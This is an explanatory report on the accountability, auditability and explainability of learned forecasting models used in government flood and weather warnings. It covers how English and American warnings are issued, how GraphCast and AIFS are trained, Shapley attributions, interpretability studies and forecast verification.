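# Accountability and auditability of AI models in government early warning

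## How official warnings are made and where AI models enter

An early warning system consists of the people, instruments, models and procedures used to detect a coming danger and tell those at risk in time to act. Governments run such systems for storms, floods, earthquakes, famine, epidemics, armed conflict and missile attack. A warning, or alert, is an official message telling the public that a danger is likely or under way. Warnings are based on forecasts, but before a warning is issued, somebody must decide that the forecast is good enough, and the danger serious enough, to justify disturbing people.

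For decades, the forecasts behind weather warnings came mostly from physics-based models, with corrections by forecasters. These models compute the future state of the atmosphere from equations of motion, heat and moisture. Since 2025, several large weather centres have also run learned models in daily service, whose behaviour comes from fitting data rather than from rules or equations that people wrote. Learned models often forecast well, but their forecasts come without reasons that officials, auditors or courts can check. A government that orders an evacuation, or fails to order one, has to account for that choice, and part of its evidence may now come from a learned model. How serious this problem is depends on which step of producing a warning uses the model.

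### From rain gauge to phone

River flooding in England is a convenient example because the agencies involved publish much of their procedure. The Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk from rivers and the sea, measures river levels with gauges across the country. It combines the readings with weather forecasts and river models to produce forecasts for particular places (Environment Agency, *Major strategy milestone achieved as flood warning service expands*, 2023).

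Forecasting happens at two levels. Nationally, the Flood Forecasting Centre, a partnership between the Environment Agency and the Met Office (the national weather service), sends government and emergency responders a five-day outlook by 11 every morning. According to the user guide to the centre's *Flood Guidance Statement*, staff rate each local authority area on two four-step scales, one for the likelihood of flooding and one for its impact, and the two ratings together determine a colour. Red requires a high likelihood of severe impacts. Yellow can mean that minor flooding is probable, or that severe flooding is possible but not expected, so the centre advises readers to check both ratings as well as the colour. The outlook is guidance for decision-makers and is not itself a warning.

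A local forecaster, the Monitoring and Forecasting Duty Officer, takes over from there. Arnal, Anspoks and colleagues (2020) interviewed six duty officers at three of the agency's seven forecasting centres in the summer of 2018 for *Are we talking just a bit of water out of bank?*, which describes the work. If the national outlook shows a high risk, the forecaster runs a local river model to get a "best estimate", a single line of expected river levels at a gauge over the next five days. When thundery showers make the rainfall uncertain, the forecaster may run the model again with, say, 200 per cent more rain over the next six hours to get a "reasonable worst case". The forecaster then checks the result against experience and a table that relates past peaks upstream to past peaks downstream. One officer said that on some slow rivers the forecast is never very good, and staff always delay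 the predicted peak by a day and lower it a little.

Officials then compare the readings or forecasts with a threshold. According to the Environment Agency's description of its warning data, officers issue an alert when the level at a selected gauge reaches a set trigger, or when the forecaster flags a coming flood. Under the National Weather Service's *Weather Forecast Office Water Resources Products Specification* (2021), US forecasters are to issue a flood warning for a point on a river when their guidance or monitoring tools indicate a chance of flooding above 80 per cent, or when reports show that flooding has begun. Between roughly 50 and 80 per cent, they may issue a flood watch, a milder notice.

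In England, a second official, the Flood Warning Duty Officer, makes the decision, according to The Flood Hub, a public information site. This officer considers information the model lacks, including fallen trees in the channel, rainfall radar, records of past floods at that gauge and how often the community has flooded. Agency guidelines recommend basing warnings on the best estimate. Arnal and colleagues found that in practice officers mostly relied on nowcasting, meaning observations and very short-range forecasts, and typically warned between 30 minutes and six hours ahead. Officers in one town would issue an alert on rainfall alone, while those in another waited for the river to rise. One interviewee described pressure to act for political or reputational reasons.

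UKCEH's *Flood alerts and warnings* lists three grades of message: a flood alert (flooding is possible), a flood warning (flooding is expected, act immediately) and a severe flood warning (danger to life). The officer usually writes free text after a standard opening. The agency sends the message by text, phone or email to people who have signed up (Environment Agency, 2025), who numbered over 1.6 million in 2023. Where lives are at risk, the authorities can also send an Emergency Alert to every mobile phone in an area. The first such alert for flooding was sent in the early hours of 23 May 2024, for two hamlets on the River Roe south of Carlisle, according to *Advances in flood forecasting* (Duffy, 2024).

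People then have to act on the warning, and a good forecast can be wasted if they don't. *Early warning of complex climate risk with integrated artificial intelligence* (Reichstein, Benson and colleagues, 2025) compares the whole warning process to a chain that largely depends on its weakest link. It gives the example of the 2021 flood in Germany's Ahr valley. The weather services forecast the storm and warned of it correctly and in time, but nobody anticipated what the water would do, and the authorities did not take adequate measures. A better weather model would have changed little there, or in north-eastern Germany, where a similar storm a few weeks earlier had done almost no damage because the land is flatter and sandier.

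### What an outsider can check without AI

Much of this is public, including the English risk matrix and the American 80 per cent rule. The American instruction also specifies what a message must contain. A river flood warning, for example, must give the observed level, the flood level and the forecast, so a reader can later check the forecast against the gauge reading. The Flood Forecasting Centre (2026) publishes its targets in its strategic plan, including giving three days' notice of significant flooding and issuing 95 per cent of morning statements on time. In its annual review for 2024 to 2025, it also listed five months in which its longer-range outlook had failed to account for significant inland floods.

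Individual decisions are harder to examine. The agency knows from its rota which duty officer was on call, but the public usually sees only the name of the office, and several American message formats make the forecaster's name or identification number optional. The Environment Agency scores each warning in a database, using criteria such as whether flooding followed and whether the warning came too late. But Arnal and colleagues noted that the database did not include the forecasts or the state of the river catchment at the time. An outsider could use it to learn that a warning was wrong, but not whether the officer had good grounds for it.

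So the older system is not especially open, since much of it relies on the judgement of people who know their rivers. It is still accountable, because an inquiry can find the person who made a judgement and ask for their reasons. A machine-learning model should be compared with this system rather than an ideal one.

### Accountability and its neighbours

Writers on this subject often confuse five recurring terms. Suppose a street floods at four in the morning and the warning arrives at five.

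*Accountability* is a duty to explain and justify a decision to a body that can question it and impose consequences. The Environment Agency has to answer for the late warning to ministers, to a parliamentary committee and perhaps to a court. *Auditability* is the degree to which an outsider can reconstruct and test how a result was produced. One test is whether an independent engineer could run the same version of the river model on the gauge readings from two o'clock and get the same result. *Explainability* is the degree to which the people who must judge an output can follow the reasons for it, and a system that lacks it is opaque. A conventional river model's forecast can be explained by how much rain fell, how wet the ground already was and how long the water takes to come down the valley. *Transparency* means that people outside the system can get information about it, such as the warning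 criteria and the record of past errors. *Contestability* means that there is a way to challenge an alert and have it changed, withdrawn or remedied. For example, a resident may be able to ring the duty officer to report a broken gauge and get the alert corrected.

A system can have one of these without the next. The officer may explain the delay well from memory, but nobody can audit that explanation if the forecast wasn't saved. A complete log would make an audit possible, but it would achieve little if no outside body had the power to demand it. An inquiry may hold the agency to account a year later, but that is too late for a family that wanted a mistaken alert withdrawn that night.

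Transparency and explainability differ most in learned models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that supplies forecasts to national weather services, describes the training data, evaluation and known limitations of its main learned model in *AIFS ENS 2.0* (2026). A reader can study the whole description and still not know why a particular forecast puts heavy rain over one valley and not the next.

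### Learned models in service in 2026

Most research on AI for early warning concerns the first stages of the warning process. In *The role of artificial intelligence for early warning systems*, Tiggeloven, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 324 papers and classed 55 per cent under knowledge of risks and 38 per cent under monitoring and forecasting. Only 6 per cent concerned sending warnings, and 1 per cent the response. Of the 158 locations they found in the papers, about 79 per cent were research cases, and the rest were prototypes or working systems. Agencies may well use tools that no paper describes, but the systems in service show much the same pattern.

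ECMWF put its first learned model, which produces a single forecast, into operation in February 2025. On 1 July that year it added an ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that show the range of possible weather. The ensemble runs alongside the physics-based system (ECMWF, 2025). Version 2 of both learned models went live on 12 May 2026. ECMWF (2026) reported that the single-forecast version predicts waves substantially better in the medium range than the physics-based model released the same day. ECMWF's forecasts serve as guidance for national services and other users, and the national services issue the warnings.

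The American weather agency NOAA brought three global AI models into operation in December 2025, one of them a hybrid that combines learned and physics-based forecasts, and presented them as faster and more accurate guidance for forecasters. China's state weather service, the China Meteorological Administration, listed four AI weather models in *Spotlight on CMA's AI-abled meteorological applications* (2025), including Fenglei, which makes nowcasts. Fenglei's output is also best classed as guidance, but a nowcast comes closer to the warning decision than a ten-day forecast does. If Chinese forecasters work at all like the English duty officers, who mostly based their warnings on nowcasts, there is less time to correct an error in such a model.

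AI adoption is more mixed in flood forecasting. The Republic of Korea added learned river-level models to its national flood forecasting in 2024, as guidance that a forecaster checks before a warning goes out. In May 2026 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and water, began a five-year, Korean-funded project that draws on Korean experience to strengthen flood forecasting in other countries. AI methods will be among those the project explores, according to the WMO's *Artificial intelligence* page. ECMWF describes its own learned river-flow model in *AIFL* (2026). England's Flood Forecasting Centre is further behind and aims to have tried at least three uses of AI by 2027. Costa (2026) reported in *New AI early warning system for major floods to pilot in Dublin* that the city is about to start a pilot that could give council staff and response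 teams 13 to 21 hours' notice of major floods.

The same AI model's forecasts can serve as guidance for officials in one country and as public alerts in another, as with Google's Flood Hub. Google trains one model on river-flow records from much of the world and applies it to rivers without gauges. The service covers 80 countries and forecasts floods up to seven days ahead. According to Columbia University's *AI for Early Warning Systems and Anticipatory Action*, a summary of an expert panel that included a Google researcher, some governments may welcome Google sending alerts directly to the public, while others use the forecasts in their own work or keep full control of what the public receives.

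The news agency IANS (2026) reported in *AI Flood Warning System for Andhra Pradesh Cities* that the Indian state has a new platform, first deployed in the city of Vijayawada, that gives up to six hours' notice of flash floods, identifies danger spots ward by ward and issues automated alerts.

Forecasts are most closely tied to the release of money in food crises. Aid agencies use the term anticipatory action for a scheme in which the trigger, activities and funding are agreed in advance. The World Food Programme, Oxford University, ECMWF and the weather services of Kenya and Ethiopia are building AI rainfall forecasts into such a scheme. According to Columbia University's summary, this work is under way and the Kenyan service is still comparing the new forecasts with its existing ones. The forecasts therefore serve as guidance for now, with the aim of using them as triggers later.

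Forecasts of epidemics and conflict mostly inform analysts. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collect influenza forecasts from outside teams, some of which use machine learning, and combine them into a forecast of hospital admissions. Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo publish monthly predictions of deaths in armed conflict. Governments and aid organisations may act on these forecasts, but neither automatically triggers phone alerts.

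### Guidance and automatic triggers

The WMO holds that human experts remain responsible for evaluating AI output and turning it into action, and that national weather and water services must remain the authoritative source of public warnings. The law on who may issue warnings is a separate matter. Human evaluation is at least possible when AI output is used as guidance, because an official can review it before warning the public. An automatic trigger issues the warning without that review, so the human decision is the choice of threshold, made months earlier.

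Acting on a forecast pays on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability of the event, *L* is the loss that acting would prevent, and *C* is the cost of acting. The threshold for acting is therefore a probability of *C*/*L*. If moving stock out of a warehouse costs a tenth of the damage it would avoid, the owner should act at any probability above 10 per cent, far below the 80 per cent at which the American service warns. A hospital that would have to move patients has a much higher cost, and so a higher threshold, which means one public trigger cannot suit both. The calculation also assumes that floods forecast at 10 per cent happen about one time in ten, and it leaves out the loss of trust from repeated false alarms.

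The people who set the threshold and accepted the model behind it are therefore accountable for the trigger, and an inquiry will need their written reasons. Sometimes an automatic trigger is the only workable arrangement. Tiggeloven and colleagues point out that an earthquake may leave only seconds between detection and impact, too little time for any duty officer to decide.

Warnings can be automated without a learned model. When strikes threatened to leave it short of duty officers, the Environment Agency arranged for its existing forecasting systems to send standardised flood warnings automatically. The National Flood Forum, which represents people at risk of flooding, objected that automated messages without local interpretation might not match local conditions, and that moving furniture and vulnerable relatives unnecessarily wears people out. Duffy, the agency's chief executive, nevertheless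 listed technology to help issue warnings automatically among its improvements in 2024. The Forum's objection was to the lack of an officer's interpretation, so it would apply equally to an excellent learned model that sent warnings directly to the public.

A forecast can also act as a trigger rather than guidance when an official issues the warning but always does what the forecast indicates. Arnal and colleagues found that in some areas of England, the forecaster simply tells the warning officer when to issue a warning.

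### Alerts about places and alerts about persons

The alerts described so far concern places or populations, such as a stretch of river, a ward or a district short of food. Some government systems instead raise alerts about named individuals, such as a score that marks a family for a visit from child protection officers, or a flag against a traveller at a border. These systems may use the same kinds of model, but different people are able to challenge the results.

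Flood warnings and their outcomes are public, so residents, shopkeepers, the local council, journalists and any hydrologist with access to the gauge data can all see whether the water came. But they often have no personal claim, because the warning was not addressed to anyone in particular and its burden is spread thinly across many people. People whom the system failed to warn are in a worse position because they have no message to dispute. Challenges therefore tend to come from groups, such as the National Flood Forum, and to target the system more than individual alerts.

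A person who is the subject of an alert has an obvious reason to object and may have a legal right to do so, but may never learn that the alert exists. An alert about a person is also harder to check against later events than a flood warning is. If officials intervene and no harm follows, they may have prevented it, or there may never have been a danger. Outsiders can seldom help settle the question, because the evidence is usually confidential.

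Conflict forecasts fall in between. They concern populations, but their readers are often ministries and aid organisations far away, and people living in a district marked as dangerous may not know about the forecast. Flood and heat warnings could also become less public. Reichstein and colleagues discuss proposals to tailor warnings to individuals according to their vulnerability and ability to cope. Such a warning might save someone whom a general message would miss. But it would depend on personal information, and neighbours who received different advice could no longer check it by comparing their warnings.

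## Why learned forecasting models are hard to explain

An English duty officer can explain a flood forecast by its physical causes. A learned model may produce an equally good forecast, but because of how developers build these models, few of its many multiplications correspond to anything a hydrologist could name.

### How an AI weather model works

Google DeepMind's GraphCast is several years old, but much of the research on the inner workings of weather models uses it. According to *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), the model represents the weather at one moment as a grid of 1,038,240 points covering the globe. Each point has five values for the surface and six (temperature, humidity, wind and so on) for each of 37 levels of the atmosphere. That is 227 values per point, or nearly 236 million per grid. GraphCast takes in the grids for now and six hours ago and predicts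 the grid for six hours ahead. To forecast further, the program feeds the output back in as input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

GraphCast computes each forecast step in three stages. An encoder converts the grid into lists of 512 numbers, one list for each of 40,962 points on a coarser mesh. A processor revises the lists 16 times, each time combining a point's list with those of other points, both near and far. A decoder then converts the lists back into temperatures, winds and rainfall. Most of this computation is multiplication and addition, and the multipliers are the model's 36.7 million parameters.

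GraphCast's parameters start at random values, and training adjusts them. The developers used 39 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model. The training program runs GraphCast on a past state, compares the output with the ERA5 state six hours later, and calculates the average squared error. It then works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts each one accordingly. Training took about four weeks on 32 specialised chips. As training went on, the program ran GraphCast repeatedly on its own output to produce longer forecasts, up to three days ahead, before calculating the error. This improved GraphCast's longer forecasts.

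ECMWF trains its own model, AIFS, in much the same way. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a first phase of training on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022. In a second phase, ECMWF trains the model to forecast from its own output, using the centre's operational analyses. These are the estimates of current weather from which the centre's daily forecasts start.

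This procedure adjusts the parameters only to reduce error, without reference to physical processes, so no parameter is assigned to represent condensation or friction. Thousands of parameters may together do what one equation does in a physical model, and each may also contribute to many other calculations. The 512 positions in GraphCast's lists have no fixed meaning either. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, found that the pattern in one position could change abruptly from one processing stage to the next. Much of the change was only in how the model encoded the information, but they had to train a separate conversion for each stage before they could read it.

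Training explains some oddities of learned forecasts. A model trained to minimize squared error is penalized twice for a misplaced storm, once where it put the storm and once where the storm actually was, so it scores better by spreading an uncertain storm over a wide area. This accounts for the smoothness of many long-range AI forecasts, and perhaps for some of their trouble with extremes. An early version of AIFS sometimes forecast negative rainfall because nothing prevented it from doing so. Such explanations apply to a whole class of forecasts rather than to the single forecast an inquiry is examining.

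### Secrecy, technical literacy and scale

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three sources of opacity: a company or state may keep an algorithm secret, the people affected may lack the technical training to read it, or the nature and scale of machine learning may prevent even trained readers from understanding it. Burrell was writing about applications such as spam filters and credit scoring, but the distinction is also useful for warnings because the remedies differ. A law or procurement contract can require disclosure, and a court that lacks technical knowledge can appoint an expert, but neither remedy makes a model with 36.7 million parameters readable.

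A learned forecasting model can be largely public and still be hard to explain. ECMWF publishes the weights (trained parameters) of its ensemble model as a 2.55-gigabyte file, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. An outsider can download the file, fetch the starting conditions and produce a forecast, but cannot retrain the model exactly, because some of the data used in the last phase of training came from prototype analyses that users cannot obtain. Opening the file would not tell a magistrate why the model produced a particular forecast, and an engineer would find only the same unexplained numbers that ECMWF's own scientists have.

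Publishing a model is still very useful. The studies of GraphCast's internals described below depended on access to the model itself. Publication also lets people change one input, run the model again and see how the forecast changes, an experiment that no written description can replace.

### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

An attribution method systematically assigns each input a share of the credit for a model's output, often as a coloured map that shows which regions raised or lowered the forecast. It needs a baseline for comparison because it explains why the forecast is, say, 80 rather than some other value.

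One widely used method borrows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. Here the inputs are the players and the forecast is the winnings. For a model with *n* inputs, the credit of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ ( s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *s* is the number of inputs in that set. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's output when it receives only the inputs in *S*, with some substitute, often an average value, in place of the rest. The second bracket is therefore the change in output from adding *i* to *S*. The factorials weight each set by how often its inputs would be exactly the ones added before *i* if all inputs were added one at a time in random order. The credits sum to the difference between the forecast and the baseline.

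The number of possible sets doubles with each added input, so two inputs give four sets and 30 give more than a billion. Nobody can compute the full sum for a model with hundreds of millions of inputs, so in practice the software samples some of the sets or treats groups of inputs as a single input.

### Two models that agree until the gauge jams

Suppose a town has a rain gauge and a weather radar whose readings matched in every training record. Model A uses only the gauge and model B uses only the radar, and each repeats its instrument's reading as the forecast. Both instruments show 20 mm on average. Tonight both show 80 mm, so both models predict 80 mm.

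In model A, adding the gauge reading raises the output from 20 to 80 mm, whether or not the radar reading is already included. Adding the radar reading changes nothing. Averaging these cases, the formula gives the gauge a contribution of ½ × 60 + ½ × 60 = 60 mm and the radar a contribution of zero. In model B, the radar's contribution is 60 mm and the gauge's is zero.

| | Model A (gauge only) | Model B (radar only) |
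|---|---|---|
| Forecast, both instruments at 80 mm | 80 mm | 80 mm |
| Credit to the gauge | 60 mm | 0 mm |
| Credit to the radar | 0 mm | 60 mm |
| Forecast if the gauge jams at 20 mm | 20 mm | 80 mm |

No comparison with past events could have distinguished these models, because their forecasts were identical every time. The forecasts differ only when the instruments disagree, which may first happen during the storm that breaks the gauge. An agency using model A can learn from attribution, but not from a record of accuracy, that its warnings depend on one piece of hardware.

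Attributions show which instrument a model uses only if the software handles missing inputs suitably. The calculation above replaced a missing reading with the average, 20 mm. Another common choice is to fill in the value that usually accompanies the remaining readings. Since the gauge and radar have always agreed, the software would then replace a missing gauge reading with 80 mm whenever the radar read 80 mm. Under this rule, both models get the same attribution, 30 mm to each instrument, so the explanation no longer shows the difference between them. Both calculations are correct, but filling in the usual value only shows which instruments carry information about the rain. Someone worried about a jammed gauge needs to know which instrument the model actually uses, which filling in the average shows. Attributions in an audit report are therefore hard to interpret unless the report states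 which rule was used.

ECMWF has met a milder form of the same problem. AIFS starts each forecast from an analysis made by the centre's physics-based system, so an upgrade to that system changes the learned model's inputs. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that the 2026 upgrade raised errors in version 1's forecasts of near-surface temperature by up to 20 per cent. This happened because the new analysis differed from the data the model had trained on, not because it was worse. The developers largely corrected the problem by training version 2 partly on prototypes of the new analysis, but a small loss remained in the Arctic, where they had little winter data. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which describes an ECMWF model for longer-range forecasts, warns of the same effect when a model trained on one kind of analysis starts from another. Its developers also built a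 companion model that uses only ERA5 and so does not depend on operational analyses.

### Testing explanations against known answers

It is difficult to tell whether an attribution map for a real weather model is any good because nobody knows the correct attribution, whereas anyone can check one by hand when there are only two instruments. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, got round this by inventing a climate for which they knew the correct attribution.

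In one study, researchers generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points, using the spatial correlations found in real observations. For each map, they calculated a number representing the climate of some region by adding up a contribution from every grid point. Each point's contribution was a different piecewise linear function of the temperature there, so the overall relationship was non-linear, but the researchers knew exactly how much each point contributed. They trained a neural network on 900,000 of the maps to predict the number, and it captured more than 99 per cent of the variation in the remaining 100,000. They then applied several attribution methods to the network and compared the resulting maps with the true contributions.

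| Method | What it calculates for each input | Average correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the output for a tiny change in the input | About 0 |
| Smooth gradient | The same, averaged over copies of the input with added noise | About 0 |
| Input times gradient | The gradient multiplied by the input's value | About 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | The input's distance from a baseline, times the average gradient on the way there | About 0.8 |
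| Occlusion | Change in the output after setting the input to zero | About 0.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, basic rule | A share of the output, passed back through the network layer by layer | About 0.8 |

The two gradient methods worked as designed, but they measure how sensitive the output is to a further change in an input, not how much that input has contributed. A full reservoir may have contributed most of the water in a flood even if adding one more bucket would make no difference. The two kinds of result look alike on a map, so an official who received only one could not tell which kind it was. For one test case, the gradient map showed the eastern tropical Pacific lowering the output, while integrated gradients correctly showed it raising the output. Another variant of relevance propagation marked the whole Atlantic as raising the output when it had lowered it.

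A correlation of 0.8 is a good result, but the conditions were favourable. The network had far more data than is available for a real problem, and it had learned the relationship almost perfectly. The contributions were also additive, whereas in the atmosphere they interact. Moist air, for example, produces heavy rain only if something lifts it. The score for a real weather model could well be lower.

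The same group then tested explanation methods on networks that process images, in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022). The first network had to decide whether circular or square frames covered more of a small picture. After 450,000 examples it was right over 99 per cent of the time, and the true contribution of each pixel was again known. A second network counted atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that can bring heavy rain, in simulated weather maps. It was right 62 per cent of the time, and there was no known answer against which to check its explanations. The faults the researchers found included that some methods cannot tell whether an input counted for or against a result, and some ignore any input whose value is zero. Ignoring zeros could be a problem in a drought warning, where a rain gauge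 reading of zero may be the main evidence.

They also point out that an explanation can make physical sense and still not describe what the network does. This is a problem for much applied work, where researchers usually check an explanation by asking whether experts find it reasonable. Zheng and Chu (2025), in *Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems for Agriculture with Featural-Temporal Explanations*, trained models on weather records from four American farming counties to predict frost, hail, floods and three other hazards. They used TimeSHAP, an adaptation of the Shapley method to time series, to show which measurements mattered and on which days. Some results look sensible, such as the weight on daily minimum and maximum temperatures before frost in California. In Michigan, however, TimeSHAP gave weight to snow depth in hail forecasts, and Zheng and Chu suggest that snow may affect temperatures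 near the ground. That may be so, but snow depth also indicates the time of year, and hail is seasonal, so the model may have been using it to infer the season, and the attribution would look the same in either case.

### Looking inside the models

Attribution methods relate a model's outputs to its inputs without looking inside it. Since late 2025, several groups have used techniques developed for large language models to examine the numbers inside weather models.

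MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, examined the lists of 512 numbers that GraphCast produces halfway through its 16 rounds of processing. They learned little from the individual numbers. The best one they found for locating tropical cyclones had an F1 score of 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a high score requires both finding most cyclones and raising few false alarms. They then trained a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a dictionary of 4,096. One feature was active mainly where there were tropical cyclones and had an F1 score of 0.48.

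A feature that accompanies cyclones may play no part in forecasting them, so MacMillan and Ouellette changed it to see whether the forecast changed. They ran a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida from 28 August 2021 several times, raising or lowering the feature by 5, 10 or 50 per cent at every step. The forecast storm grew stronger when they raised the feature and weaker when they lowered it, but it kept roughly to its path and still died out over land. The winds and pressures remained in the balance that physics requires, except when they raised the feature by 50 per cent, which produced an impossible storm. This is the best evidence so far that a feature inside a weather model works as a representation of a hurricane.

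Other features are harder to interpret. Two followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. MacMillan and Ouellette think the model inferred it, but they stress that they have shown only a correlation, and many things in the polar regions vary with the seasons. Some features responded to the layout of GraphCast's mesh and often had nothing to do with the weather, and it is unknown whether these do any harm.

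A more basic difficulty is that the dictionary is not unique. For *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues trained five dictionaries on the same stage of GraphCast, changing only the random starting point, and compared the results with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. The leading cyclone feature was different each time. Its typical score for position ranged from 0.35 to 0.51, and its lead over the runner-up varied from large to almost none. The general arrangement recurred, with several features carrying information about a cyclone's position and some of those also reflecting the shape of its pressure field. Liu and colleagues add that their results show only correspondence, and that it would take experiments like the one on Ida to find out whether GraphCast relies on these features.

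Even the best feature was unreliable at the times that matter for warnings. During Hurricane Dorian in 2019, it matched the mature storm closely, with a score of 0.85 on 1 September. But it was weak and patchy while the storm was forming, and it faded before the storm ended. An inquiry into whether a model had detected a developing cyclone could therefore get one answer from this dictionary and a different one from another, and neither would be simply wrong.

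Beylich and colleagues instead asked what the forecast would look like if processing stopped early in GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, three models with quite different designs. In all three, the large-scale pattern came first and later rounds of processing added finer detail. The agreement is striking, and the finding is useful general knowledge about how the models work, but an official could not yet give it as the reason for a particular warning.

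### Whether physics-based models are any easier to follow

A defender of learned models may reply that nobody can follow a physics-based model either. A modern one performs an enormous number of calculations for a single forecast, and no forecaster has read through them. Neither kind of model meets the standard that a person should be able to trace the whole path from observation to forecast.

The reply is right about tracing but much less right about testing. Developers of a physics-based model write separate parts for separate processes, each with a job that someone can state. One part calculates how sunlight and heat pass through the air. A physicist can run it alone, give it a cloud of known thickness and compare the result with measurements or a more exact calculation. If forecasts of night frost go wrong, investigators can check that part, then the part for heat from the soil, and possibly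 find the fault. Outsiders can increasingly do this themselves because ECMWF (2026) is making OpenIFS, a portable version of its physics-based model, open source.

Modellers, however, adjust uncertain settings until the whole model performs well, and an error in one part can hide an error in another. A part can therefore pass its own test and still make the whole model perform worse when combined with the other parts.

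A learned model has parts too, but they do not divide the work by physical process, so there is no frost module to take out and examine. The encoder and decoder convert weather data into and out of the model's internal representation, and the processor sits between them. Beylich and colleagues removed the processor and found that the encoder and decoder already produced much of the forecast. In GraphCast, these two parts alone cut the error for most variables to between 30 and 70 per cent of the error from assuming that the weather stays the same. For temperature near the ground, the changes they predicted correlated at 0.94 with those of the full GraphCast model, but the correlation was only about 0.45 in the other two models. Training had spread the forecasting across the parts in whatever way reduced the error, and it did so differently in each model.

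An investigator can test the behaviour of the whole model by changing an input, as with the jammed gauge, or by checking whether the forecast obeys physical laws that were not specified in training. Such checks find faults that accuracy scores miss. Clare and colleagues report that version 1.1 of AIFS misrepresented the Hadley circulation, a main feature of the atmosphere in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Version 2 represents it correctly, but the correction did not translate directly into better scores. The earlier version had forecast well despite the error, which the developers found by checking for it.

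Physics-based and learned models differ only in degree in how hard they are to explain, but the difference matters for accountability. After a failed warning, an agency with a physics-based model has some chance of identifying the faulty part. With a learned model, the agency can often find the conditions under which its forecasts fail, and retrain the model to do better, without being able to say what was wrong inside it.

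### Simpler models and hybrids

One option is to use an interpretable model, which Cains, Wirz and colleagues define in *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024) as one whose workings a person can understand without additional techniques. The table of upstream and downstream flood peaks that English forecasters consult is an example, because anyone can look up a row and see which past floods it is based on.

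A simpler model may be less accurate. Mamalakis and colleagues tested this in their artificial climate by fitting a linear regression, which gives each grid point one fixed weight, to the same data as the neural network. The regression explained 65 per cent of the variation, against more than 99 per cent for the network. Its attributions were also worse, with an average correlation of only about 0.55 with the true contributions, compared with 0.8 for the network's, because even a clear explanation of a model reproduces the model's errors about the system. This is a serious argument against choosing simplicity for its own sake. However, the researchers had deliberately built a non-linear system and supplied nearly a million examples of it. A simple model might lose little or no accuracy on a river with 30 years of records and a handful of floods. An agency can find out only by testing both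 kinds of model on its own rivers.

MacMillan and Ouellette hope that researchers will be able to extract understandable structure from large models instead of building small ones, which would make the choice unnecessary. The differences among the five dictionaries suggest that this will take some time. Zheng and Chu summarise the opposite proposal from O'Loughlin and colleagues (2025), which is to stop explaining models after the fact and instead design them like physics-based climate models, in parts that scientists can evaluate one by one.

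Several kinds of hybrid partly achieve that. The simplest adds physical limits to a learned model. Moldovan and colleagues gave AIFS a final layer that turns negative rainfall into zero and prevents the rain from convective showers from exceeding the total, which the earlier version had often allowed. This did not reduce accuracy, and it substantially improved the rainfall forecasts, apparently because the model no longer had to learn to output exactly zero on dry days. Since the limits are a few lines of code, an auditor can read them and be certain that they hold. But they guarantee little else. The developers did not try to make the model conserve mass or energy, and a forecast that satisfies every limit can still put the rain in the wrong county.

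A deeper hybrid keeps a physics-based core and uses a learned component for what the core leaves out. MacMillan and Ouellette cite a model of this type by Kochkov and colleagues (2024), in which the learned component's adjustments showed some signs of being interpretable. An investigator can test the core alone and, because the learned component adjusts physical quantities, can see how much it warmed or dried the air at each step. The reasons for an adjustment remain as obscure as before, but they concern a smaller part of the forecast. Whether this design reduces accuracy would have to be measured for each hazard, because a good score for ordinary temperatures would not show that the model forecasts flash floods well.

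Combining the finished forecasts of a learned model and a physics-based model, as NOAA's hybrid does, is easier still. This doesn't make the learned model any less opaque, but the two forecasts remain available separately, so when the combined forecast is wrong, someone can at least see which one caused the error.

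## Checking a model against what happened

If an agency keeps its forecasts and somebody records what the weather then did, an outsider can compare the two to find out how often a model is right, without knowing how it works. Meteorologists call this verification, and it works the same way for a neural network, a physics-based model or an experienced officer's judgement. Verification does not explain any single forecast, but it is the best evidence available for a model whose workings nobody can follow. In the article *Forecasting the Future*, Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues (2025), officials of the WMO and several weather services, call it a crucial step before AI forecasts enter operational use.

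### A thousand days on one river

Suppose a model decides each day whether to warn of a flood on one river, and an auditor collects the results for 1,000 days.

| | Flood | No flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 15 hits | 25 false alarms | 40 |
| No warning | 5 misses | 955 quiet days | 960 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of floods that the model warned of, 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no flood followed, 25 out of 40, or 62.5 per cent. The model was right on 970 of the 1,000 days, so its accuracy was 97 per cent. A model that never issued a warning would have been right on 980 days, for an accuracy of 98 per cent. Days without floods are so common that they largely determine the accuracy figure.

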